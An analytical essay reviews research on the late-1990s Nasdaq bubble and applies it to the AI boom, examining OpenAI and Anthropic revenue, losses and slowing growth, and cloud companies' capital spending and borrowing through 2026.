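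In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (working paper 2004, journal version 2006), Pástor and Veronesi use this arithmetic against Ofek and Richardson's valuation of the internet sector, which treated future growth as known. Suppose a share costs 50 times next year's dividend and investors require a return of 20% a year. If they are sure about growth, it has to be 18% a year to justify the price. If their growth estimate has a standard deviation (its typical error) of 4 percentage points, average growth of about 13% is enough.

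Many technology companies paid no dividends, so the full model uses book value, which is a company's assets minus its debts as recorded in its accounts. On 10 March 2000 the Nasdaq companies together were worth 8.55 times book value. In one version of the model, investors expect these companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than older companies do, for an average of 20 years. If investors were certain of that advantage, the Nasdaq would have been worth only 4.87 times book value. The model produces the actual figure of 8.55 if investors' estimate of the advantage has a standard deviation of 3.38 percentage points. With that much uncertainty, the model also predicts that the index's volatility will be about 47% a year. Its actual volatility in 2000 was between 41% and 47%.

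The same model offers a possible reason for the crash. The Nasdaq companies' return on book value fell from 9% in 1999 to minus 3% in 2000. Investors who are very unsure about the long run learn a lot from one bad year, and in the model they cut their estimate of the advantage from 3 percentage points to 0.9.

All this depends heavily on how long the uncertain growth can last. The last column below repeats the simple example, but growth returns to 6% after 20 years:

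| Growth | Price as a multiple of next year's payout, if growth lasts for ever | If it returns to 6% after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, certain | 25 | 25 |
| 3% | 14 | 17 |
| 9% | 100 | 37 |
| Even chance of 3% or 9% | 57 | 27 |

With the time limit, uncertainty adds less than a tenth to the price instead of more than doubling it. Pástor and Veronesi's model is less sensitive, partly because the companies' advantage ends at a random date and could last for many decades. Even so, shortening the advantage's average life from 20 years to 15 raises its required size from 3 points to 5.

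The volatility check is also weaker than it looks, because prices would have swung just as much if excitable speculators had been setting them. Pástor and Veronesi claim only that the prices of March 2000 don't prove investors were irrational. Their case is reasonable for the Nasdaq as a whole, which included profitable companies such as Microsoft and Intel. It is harder to believe for companies like Amazon, which in their model had to earn about 10 percentage points a year more than older companies to justify their prices, even after allowing for uncertainty.

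### How prices can fall while a technology succeeds

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, offer a different reason for the fall, which doesn't depend on bad news about profits. While a new technology is small, its failure hurts only a few companies, and an investor who owns many kinds of shares loses little. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, a disappointment hurts nearly every company and household at once. Investors can no longer protect themselves by owning many kinds of shares, so they require a higher return, which lowers share prices.

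In the simple example, where payouts are certain to grow at 6%, raising the discount rate from 10% to 12% cuts the price from 25 times the payout to 17 times. Payouts would have to be 50% higher to keep the price the same. In the model, prices rise at first because good news about profits outweighs the increase in the discount rate. They fall later, although the technology is doing well, because the higher discount rate then has the larger effect.

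Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In 1997, when older American shares moved 1%, the Nasdaq typically moved 1% too, but by mid-2002 it typically moved 2%, so technology shares had become much more exposed to movements in the whole market. American railway shares changed in a similar way in the 1850s, when the lines were spreading west, and they fell further than other shares before and during 1857.

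Investors in the model don't know which technologies will succeed. They never expect prices to fall, and on average they earn a fair return. The rise and fall in prices shows up only because historians later pick out the technologies that succeeded.

The paper won a $75,000 prize (FARFE, *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize*), and commentators often apply it to AI. But Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the original code and found that the crash depends on a simplifying assumption. In the simple version, the economy can adopt the technology only on one fixed date, eight years after its invention. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, so risk jumps. In the more realistic version, the economy can adopt the technology at any time. Good news then brings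 the expected date forward gradually, risk rises gradually, and share prices climb until adoption.

Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the two versions behaved alike. But for the realistic version, they showed the ratio of price to book value, which rises and falls. Gutierrez and Ready found that the price itself doesn't fall, because book value grows faster than the ratio shrinks, and they could produce a crash only with settings they consider implausible.

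They also found that technology shares and expected profits fell together after March 2000. If a higher discount rate had caused the crash, shares should have fallen while expected profits were still rising. This is strong evidence against the 2009 explanation of the internet crash, but it fits the earlier one, in which bad profits lowered investors' expectations.

### Why sceptics did not bring prices down

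Short-sellers bet against a share by borrowing it and selling it, hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. If sceptics can't borrow enough shares, the most optimistic buyers set the price.

*DotCom Mania*, by Ofek and Richardson, compared 273 internet companies with 3,946 others in February 2000. Short-sellers had sold 2.8% of the average internet company's shares, compared with 1.8% for the other companies. Internet shares cost about one percentage point a year more to borrow than other shares, and 46% of internet stocks were among the 10% of all stocks that were hardest to borrow. Institutional investors held 26% of the median internet company, compared with 40% of the median company outside the sector.

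The best evidence comes from the dates when insiders could start selling. When a company lists, its founders, staff and early backers usually promise to keep their shares for about six months. Ofek and Richardson studied 305 internet companies that listed between January 1998 and April 2000. In the five trading days up to the end of the restriction, these companies' shares did 4.1% worse than other internet shares. Fewer than one insider per company sold shares in the month before the restriction ended, compared with about four per company each month afterwards.

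The fall continued for months. Ofek and Richardson compared the six months before the restriction ended with the six months after. Until February 2000, shares did 26 percentage points worse in the later period, or 35 points worse including the four weeks around the end date. Investors had known since each company listed when its restriction would end. If enough sceptics had been able to act earlier, the price would have fallen before insiders could sell.

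Ofek and Richardson link the crash to the unusually large number of restrictions on insider sales that ended in 2000. This part of their argument is less certain, because after March 2000 shares no longer did worse once insiders could sell. They attribute this change to optimists having already lost faith. That may be right, but it is hard to think of a result their theory could not have explained.

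Battalio and Schultz (2006), in *Options and the Bubble*, raise a more serious objection, which is that ordinary investors could have bet against internet shares quite cheaply. An investor can do this without borrowing the shares by trading options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Ofek and Richardson had found signs that share prices differed from the prices implied by options, and took this as proof that short-selling was blocked. Battalio and Schultz used more precise price records from within each day and found that the gaps almost disappeared.

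So a shortage of shares to borrow cannot fully explain the high prices, and investors' fear of losing money by short-selling probably mattered as much. Someone who short-sells a share at $100 loses $200 if its price triples, and many internet shares tripled in 1999.

Individual shares provide clearer evidence of error, because their correct price can sometimes be calculated with simple arithmetic. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes how the network company 3Com listed its subsidiary Palm, which made hand-held computers. In March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public and promised to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

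Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share came with about $145 worth of Palm. It also came with more than $10 of cash and securities and part of a profitable business. Yet 3Com closed at $81.81, which meant investors were valuing the rest of 3Com at minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion. Newspapers explained the mistake the next day, but it lasted about two months.

Lamont and Thaler found 18 such cases between 1996 and 2000, and in six of them investors had clearly valued the rest of the parent at less than zero. Buying the parent and short-selling the subsidiary would have returned about 30% on average by the time the parent announced the handover date. Few people could do this, because shares in a newly listed subsidiary were scarce and expensive to borrow. The public held at most $2.5 billion of Palm shares. The Palm case shows that eager buyers can push a scarce share to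 an absurd price, but not that they did the same to a sector worth $943 billion.

In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999, often by adding ".com". The companies' shares gained 74% more than comparable shares over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was about as large for companies that had little to do with the internet, which suggests that investors were not just responding to real changes of business. Rau and other colleagues later found that after the crash, investors rewarded companies for removing ".com" from their names. Most of the companies were small, so this too is evidence about the mood of some buyers more than about the whole market.

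Hedge funds, which invest professionally for wealthy clients and can short-sell freely, might have corrected such errors, but they instead invested heavily in technology shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the quarterly disclosures of 53 hedge fund managers. In September 1999 these managers had 29% of their share portfolios in highly priced technology companies, which made up only 17% of the market. They then cut their holdings, often selling a particular share before it fell. The disclosures leave out short positions, but the funds' returns also moved with technology shares, so short positions can't have cancelled out much of this investment.

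The managers' timing across many shares suggests that a good number of them expected a fall and thought they could sell before it, although they may have bought because they believed in the companies and sold when they changed their minds. Avoiding technology shares was risky too. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management did so, lost clients as the boom went on, and announced its closure in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked.

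### Every company priced as the winner

In *The Big Market Delusion*, Cornell and Damodaran (2020) explain that investors back more rivals than a market can support because they study one company at a time, are too confident in the one they choose and pay too little attention to its competitors.

Suppose five companies compete for a new market that will have $100 billion in annual revenue ten years from now, and one of them will win all of it. With a 20% profit margin, a price-to-earnings ratio of 20 at that point and a discount rate of 10%, the winner will be worth $400 billion then, or $154 billion today. If the five are equally strong, each has a 20% chance of winning and should cost $31 billion. But if investors in each company think its chance is 40%, they will pay $62 billion for it. The five together will then cost $308 billion, twice what the winner is worth today.

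None of those buyers is obviously foolish, because a 40% chance of winning is believable for any one company. The error appears only when somebody adds up the five companies' chances. The buyers who picked the winner will more than double their money in today's terms, and people will remember them when the next boom comes.

The example also shows a limit to the rational account. Only doubt about the size or profitability of the whole market can raise the combined value of the five companies. Doubt about which one will win cannot, because one company's gain is another's loss. The internet boom had plenty of both kinds of doubt, and investors who confused them would have paid too much.

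Cornell and Damodaran's argument is weak because it relies on an estimate of the market's size. They also apply it to the online advertising companies of 2015, but American online advertising grew fivefold over the next ten years. Successful companies also find new markets, as Amazon did with cloud computing. For the internet companies of 2000, though, the gap between required and actual sales was too wide for such growth to save most shareholders from losses.

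### What followed other steep rises

The internet boom is a single case, and the explanations above were all made with hindsight. To test Eugene Fama's doubts about bubbles, Greenwood, Shleifer and You looked for rules that an investor could have applied at the time. They found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of those cases (53%), the shares fell by at least 40% at some point in the next two years.

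The risk of a crash grew with the size of the rise. It was about 20% after an industry's shares had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, and about 80% after they had beaten it by 150 points. Yet average returns after a steep rise were not unusually low, because the industries that didn't crash often kept climbing. Even in the industries that crashed, prices peaked about half a year after they had doubled, at a level about 30% higher, so anyone who sold when they doubled would have missed that gain.

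Fama was therefore right that a steep price rise alone does not predict poor returns. It does predict a higher chance of a crash, and Greenwood and colleagues could partly distinguish the booms that crashed from those that did not. Before a crash, prices tended to be more volatile and to rise at an accelerating pace, and companies tended to sell more new shares. Several industries often boomed at once, so the 40 cases are not fully independent and the percentages are less precise than they look.

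The economic historian Carlota Perez gives crashes a larger role. *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes five great surges of technology since 1771, including railways, mass production and computing, each lasting about half a century. In the first half, which Perez calls installation, investors put large sums into new companies and networks, and share prices stop reflecting profits. A crash follows, and governments often write new rules. In the second half, deployment, the rest of the economy uses the cheap new networks, and steadier companies earn the profits.

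Britain's railways and the internet both fit this sequence well, but other cases fit less well. For example, Americans already owned more than 20 million cars when share prices crashed in 1929, so much of the deployment came before the crash. The sequence is better as a description than as a forecast, because it is based on only five surges and Perez chose their dates knowing how each one ended. It is also unclear where AI belongs in the sequence, because Perez has argued that AI is a late part of the computing surge rather than the start of a new one.

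Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who also worked on the study of internet companies' survival, compared 88 technologies from about 150 years for their book *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). To avoid choosing only famous booms, they included technologies that had not produced bubbles. Bubbles were more likely when nobody knew how the technology would make money, when investors could buy shares in companies that did little else, when many inexperienced people were investing, and when the technology made a good story.

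In 2025 Goldfarb applied these conditions to AI for an article in *Wired* and scored it 8 on a scale from 0 to 8. The full score is debatable because OpenAI and Anthropic had not listed their shares, so small investors mostly had to invest in AI through the chipmaker Nvidia or the large cloud companies, which had other profitable businesses. The scale also relies on judgement, and a high score cannot be used to predict when a crash might happen.

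### The two main accounts applied to AI

In *The AI boom* (17 August 2026), Andersson, Breckenfelder and three other economists at the European Central Bank use both the rational and the behavioural accounts to judge AI shares. They begin with the share prices of large American companies relative to their average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years, a ratio that was close to its record. They conclude that a correction is likely, whether or not investors are being rational.

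Andersson and colleagues follow Pástor and Veronesi in their rational explanation. Nvidia's share price had risen twentyfold since 2022, and they suggest buyers were paying for a small chance of enormous success. They expect prices to fall as AI's risks spread to the whole economy, unless profits grow fast enough to compensate. In the behavioural explanation, overconfident buyers push prices too high, and prices may fall more sharply when that confidence fades. Andersson and colleagues stress that nobody can know in advance when a correction will come, and that prices could still be higher after it than they were in August.

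The five economists are most concerned about who would bear the losses. Households in the euro area held about €440 billion in American technology shares, much of it through index funds, and many may not have realised how concentrated those funds were. If clients withdraw their money after a fall, the funds have to sell shares, which lowers prices further. Governments and central banks also had much less room to soften the damage than in 2001. The economists were giving their own views, not the bank's.

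The model does not fully support the economists' claim that a correction is likely even if prices are rational. Investors in the model never expect a fall, because they would sell at once if they did. The economists also rely on the 2009 paper without answering the criticism Gutierrez and Ready had published five months earlier. They found that AI companies' profits and share prices rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, with no sign that good news had begun to push prices down. Their data end before the falls of 2026.

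Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) draws the more cautious conclusion from the same research that ratios such as price to earnings will fall as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. This can happen without shareholders losing money. If a company's profit triples while its price-to-earnings ratio halves, its market value still rises by half.

The behavioural explanation gives a better reason to expect a correction, since prices raised by overconfidence should fall when buyers lose confidence. But applying it to AI shares requires evidence that their buyers are overconfident, and Andersson and colleagues offer little beyond the high prices themselves.

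## AI revenue from the release of ChatGPT to December 2026

High share prices are reasonable if sales are growing fast enough to support them, and the leading AI companies have grown faster than the internet companies did. The two largest companies that specialise in AI models are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes its rival Claude. Their combined revenue rose from $4.1 billion in all of 2024 to about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

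### Recognised revenue

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $0.4 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion | $17.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | about $10.4 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $18.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion | about $27 billion |
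| First nine months of 2026 | about $22.4 billion | $33.2 billion | about $56 billion |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because it had to publish accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. It added its third-quarter results in an amended prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes the amended prospectus in detail. The 2024 figure comes from *Everyone Sees Anthropic’s $104B Loss* (Sirois, 2026).

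OpenAI is not publicly listed and does not publish accounts. Its yearly figures come from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). For 2026, only press reports are available. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* collects those for the first quarter, and Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) collects those for the second and third.

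The two companies also count some sales differently. Suppose a business buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud platform and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. OpenAI would record only the $80 it keeps on some of its partner sales, as Dina notes. Profit is the same either way, but part of Anthropic's lead in revenue comes from this accounting choice.

Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from charges based on how much customers used Claude, and the rest from subscriptions, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and they provided 74% of revenue. Customers who had already been buying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

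Anthropic has become less dependent on a few large customers. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to Reuters figures quoted in 程 (2026), *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, although the five largest still provided about a quarter. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, so enforcing those rules would reduce its sales.

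### Annualised revenue

OpenAI prefers to publicise its annualised revenue. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explains that the company calculates this figure by adding its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of other usage based on recent data.

Suppose an AI company's subscribers pay $2 billion a month and its other customers use $300 million of computing in a typical week. Its annualised revenue is $24 billion plus $15.6 billion, or $39.6 billion. If customers trying out a new model raise usage to $450 million in the week chosen for the projection, annualised revenue rises by $7.8 billion to $47.4 billion, although the company has received only $150 million more.

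No accounting standard defines annualized revenue, and Augment warns investors not to treat it as an audited result. In October 2026, OpenAI's figure turned out to be about $20 billion lower than investors had been led to expect. It was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Landymore reports that this was 20% below what the company had hoped for, which implies a target of about $62 billion.

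The September figure is at least consistent with recognised revenue. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion equals $40 billion a year, but sales had grown by almost 50% since the previous quarter. If sales rose steadily, by the end of September they were running about 21% above the quarter's average, at $48 billion to $49 billion a year.

Recognised revenue can also rise after sales have stopped growing. If OpenAI's annualised revenue stays at $50 billion until the end of December, its fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, even though sales will not have grown since September.

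Anthropic's annualised revenue shows how quickly growth can change. The first and fourth figures below come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the second from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, and the others from Sacra, which estimated the last one itself:

| Date | Annualised revenue | Doubling time since the previous date |
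|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | – |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | about 3 months |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | about 4 months |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | about 2 months |
| July 2026 | $65 billion | about 4 months |
| October 2026 | $80 billion | about 10 months |

Anthropic's sales more than doubled from $14 billion in February to $30 billion in April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. At that pace, they would have reached well over $150 billion by October.

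Annualising revenue also means assuming that customers will keep buying. Herrera and Kahn (2026) point out in *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The company, however, has promised to pay for computing years ahead. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, or about two months of sales at October's pace.

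### How much faster than the internet companies

The next table compares AI companies with the internet businesses at the same size, using recognised revenue for both:

| | $1 billion to $10 billion | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 1 year (2025–2026) | 0.3 years |
| OpenAI | about 2 years (2023–2025) | 0.55 years |
| AWS | about 5 years (2011–2016) | about 1.5 years |
| US online advertising | 7 years (1997–2004) | 2.1 years |
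| Amazon, all sales | 7 years (1999–2006) | 2.6 years |

Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months passed $1 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $10 billion around April 2026. OpenAI's starting date is based on the assumption that its sales grew as fast before 2024 as they did in the following year.

On these figures, OpenAI's revenue grew nearly three times as fast as AWS's, and Anthropic's five times as fast. Even Google's, growing at over 70% a year, took about 1.3 years to double. Only American online retail comes close, and that was a whole market rather than a single company. $10 billion buys only about half as much as it did in 2000, but inflation makes little difference to doubling times this short.

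The gap in growth speed was still wide at higher revenues. Anthropic's yearly revenue grew from $10 billion to $35 billion in about six months, while the same increase took Amazon four years.

### Counting the same money twice

AI has also added to cloud revenue. AWS's sales grew 23% a year between 2020 and 2025, and their annual growth rate reached 37% in the second quarter of 2026. If AI caused the whole increase, it would add about $18 billion to sales over a year at the faster rate. This estimate is crude because AI already contributed to growth before 2026, and much of the new cloud revenue comes from AI developers.

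Adding cloud companies' revenue to AI developers' revenue counts some money twice, because developers use part of their revenue to pay cloud companies. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays $58 of that to a cloud company, the two companies report $158 of revenue, although the customer spent only $100. If the cloud company then buys $40 of chips, the total reported revenue reaches $198.

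Chip sales are an especially misleading measure of user demand because cloud companies buy chips before they know how much their users will pay for the computing. Revenue at the chipmaker Nvidia rose 103% in its latest quarter, according to Sirois, but that figure reflects the AI industry's own spending.

Some AI revenue came from investors' money rather than from users. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were about $34 billion, and its revenue covered 38% of them. TechSpot reports that $10.6 billion of OpenAI's research spending went to Microsoft, which records such payments as sales. Investors had to supply much of the cash, as they did in 1999 when internet start-ups bought advertising from one another.

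A third kind of double counting occurs when a company builds products on another company's model. The programming tool Cursor has sold access to Claude, so part of what its users pay goes to Anthropic, and both companies count that money as revenue. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore a better guide to users' spending than the industry total, though it leaves out products such as Google's Gemini.

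### Operating losses and accounting losses

OpenAI spends far more than it earns. Its operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue, rose from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Research and development alone cost $19.2 billion that year, more than its revenue. Its adjusted loss, which leaves out some costs, rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, according to Dina. Revenue grew faster than the loss, so OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of sales, down from $1.50. Landymore gives a third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion, which apparently includes the costs that the adjusted figure leaves out.

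Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 looks much worse, but hardly any of it came from running the business:

| Part of the net loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing | $94.32 billion |
| Operating loss | $1.26 billion |
| Other items outside operations | $8.46 billion |
| Net loss | $104.04 billion |

Convertible notes accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can convert the loan into shares now worth $1 billion. If the company's value triples before the investor converts, the shares are worth $3 billion and the company reports a $2 billion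 loss without paying out any cash. Anthropic's market value rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses this loss because it came from the company's rise in value and because the notes had in effect already become shares. He is right that the loss is not a bad sign for the business. But it did reflect a cost to existing shareholders, because the lenders received a large part of the company at an old, low price.

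The same kind of charge may explain much of Anthropic's loss in 2025. Its net loss was almost $42 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but its operating loss was a little over $8 billion.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Anthropic's own adjusted margin of 15% also excludes the shares it gives to employees. Those shares dilute the other owners, so 8% is the fairer figure.

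Cash flow is a stronger point in Anthropic's favour. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025.

Anthropic's margin on serving customers is higher than these results suggest. Herrera and Kahn report that serving them cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15% of revenue, and Anthropic spent far more on developing new models. Sirois, who owns the shares, gives a gross margin of 41.8% for the third quarter, but that figure matches revenue minus all computing costs, including research. The company's supporters can reasonably argue that its existing models are very profitable, but investors should treat most of the research as a running cost, because a developer that stopped making new models would soon lose customers to its rivals.

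### Signs of slower growth

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The slowdown was not only the result of its larger size, because it also added fewer dollars in the third quarter, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. OpenAI's growth rose from 18% in the second quarter to almost 50% in the third, before its annualised revenue stopped rising in the autumn. Their combined revenue grew by 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third, though they added slightly more dollars in the third.

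Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 109% to 76% and then 48% during 2025, but rose to 132% in the first quarter of 2026. The 2025 slowdown was poor evidence that customers had as much AI as they wanted, and two flat months at OpenAI are even weaker evidence.

Falling prices are the easiest to measure of several possible explanations for the slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic told investors new, cheaper model versions and contract discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so price cuts explain very little of the fall in growth from 144%. Price cuts may even have helped OpenAI, which Dina says regained momentum in the third quarter partly by cutting prices aggressively.

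The evidence for a shortage of computing capacity is stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $5 billion on extra capacity at high short-term prices, which it would not have done if it had idle computers. But because it could buy that capacity, the shortage probably reduced its profit more than its sales, and some of the computing may have been for research. OpenAI insiders said that customers had not increased their spending, which suggests weak demand. A company that could not serve its existing customers would also have little reason to cut prices.

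Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models fell behind in practical quality over the summer as OpenAI's improved. This would explain why Anthropic's revenue growth slowed while OpenAI's sped up, since many businesses use both and move work to whichever model is better. Businesses also switch for other reasons. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

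Landymore likewise attributes OpenAI's flat sales largely to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. The debut can explain only part of the problem, because the model came out in mid-November and sales were already flat in October. Customers switching also can't explain why the two companies' combined growth slowed in the third quarter, unless they were moving to other suppliers.

Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. There was little sign of this in 2025, when Anthropic grew faster in the third quarter than in the fourth.

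The effect of cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to assess. They give customers an alternative when prices seem too high. Cursor built one of its own models on Kimi K2.5, a free Chinese model, and so needs less from Anthropic. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were resisting the cost of AI, and that one person considered some open models just as good. But these complaints were a poor guide to future spending, since Anthropic's revenue was more than doubling that quarter. Open models may reduce profits more than sales if OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep cutting prices to keep customers.

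Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline, and analysts already allow for that. The average forecast of twenty analysts is about $130 billion in revenue for 2027, according to Sirois. Anthropic would reach that total if its sales doubled roughly every eleven or twelve months from October's annualized pace of $80 billion. This is slightly slower than its growth between July and October, but still faster than AWS, Google or Amazon grew when they were far smaller than Anthropic is now.

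## AI spending and who pays for it, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent $210 billion on capital expenditure that quarter, most of it for data centres and their chips. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the four companies also use this equipment for their own products and rent it to many other customers. Their capital expenditure now exceeds the cash they earn.

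### Capital expenditure

The figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from the companies' published results, and those for 2026 come from their guidance, as collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). All figures are in billions of dollars and for calendar years.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
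| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | about 155 | about 250 | about 413 | 720–740 |

The four companies' spending grew by more than 60% in both 2024 and 2025, and their guidance implies growth of about 77% in 2026. In January 2026 they had planned to spend about $640 billion that year. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October, but only because suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity.

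The companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter. The final total may be higher, because Amazon's $220 billion covers only cash purchases, while Fitzgerald also counts equipment that Amazon acquires through long leases.

None of the four has published a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, which would require 37% growth, about half the 2026 rate. *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (九万里, 2026) cites a European Central Bank estimate that large American technology companies could spend as much as $5.5 trillion in total by 2030.

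At the peak of the telecommunications boom in 2000, American businesses invested $123 billion in communications equipment, or 1.2% of national output. Spending by the four cloud companies passed that share in 2025, reaching about 1.3%. Spending of $730 billion in 2026 would be about 2.3% of a national output of roughly $32 trillion.

This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The cloud companies build worldwide, and about a third of Amazon's spending in the third quarter was for businesses other than AWS, such as its shops and warehouses. But even if a third of the $730 billion went to foreign sites and warehouses, the rest would still be 1.5% of American output. The total also excludes Oracle and the smaller companies that build data centres only to rent them out. The AI buildout is therefore larger than the telecommunications buildout was, though much smaller than British railway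 construction, which reached 7.3% of GDP in 1847.

### From cash flow to borrowing

Until recently the four companies could pay for all this themselves. Their combined free cash flow was $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025, but it fell to $150.6 billion in the year to June 2026 and $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026.

The last drop means free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was $88 billion lower than a year earlier. If the fourth quarter is worse by the same amount, the four companies will have spent about $26 billion more in 2026 than their operations brought in.

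Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, though a European fine and a large purchase of parts for computer systems it sells to others lowered that figure. Meta's was negative too.

The cloud companies have mostly turned to borrowing. *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, predicted this shift in January 2026. It also said that share prices had risen much further than bond prices could explain, so lenders were less optimistic about AI than shareholders were.

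The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) estimates that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts the share at 10%, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to Stan's *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (2026). The two institutions probably count different companies or periods, but on either measure the cloud companies have become some of the world's largest borrowers within two years.

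### Leases and promises

Some of the borrowing does not appear in the cloud companies' accounts. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes the usual arrangement, in which several investors set up a separate company to own a data centre. They put in part of the money, and the new company borrows the rest privately, often from funds that specialise in such loans. The cloud company takes a minority stake, signs a long lease, and sometimes guarantees part of the data centre's value.

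Meta is one of the companies that made such deals popular, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta therefore puts in about $8.2 billion, and other investors and lenders supply nearly $33 billion. Meta starts paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

For Meta, the rent is much like loan payments, since it owes the money whether or not it needs the computers. The main difference is that Meta can leave when the lease ends, and the owners and lenders would then have to find another tenant for a very large and specialised building. A guarantee from Meta would shift some of any resulting loss back to its shareholders, so an investor needs to read the guarantee to know who carries the risk.

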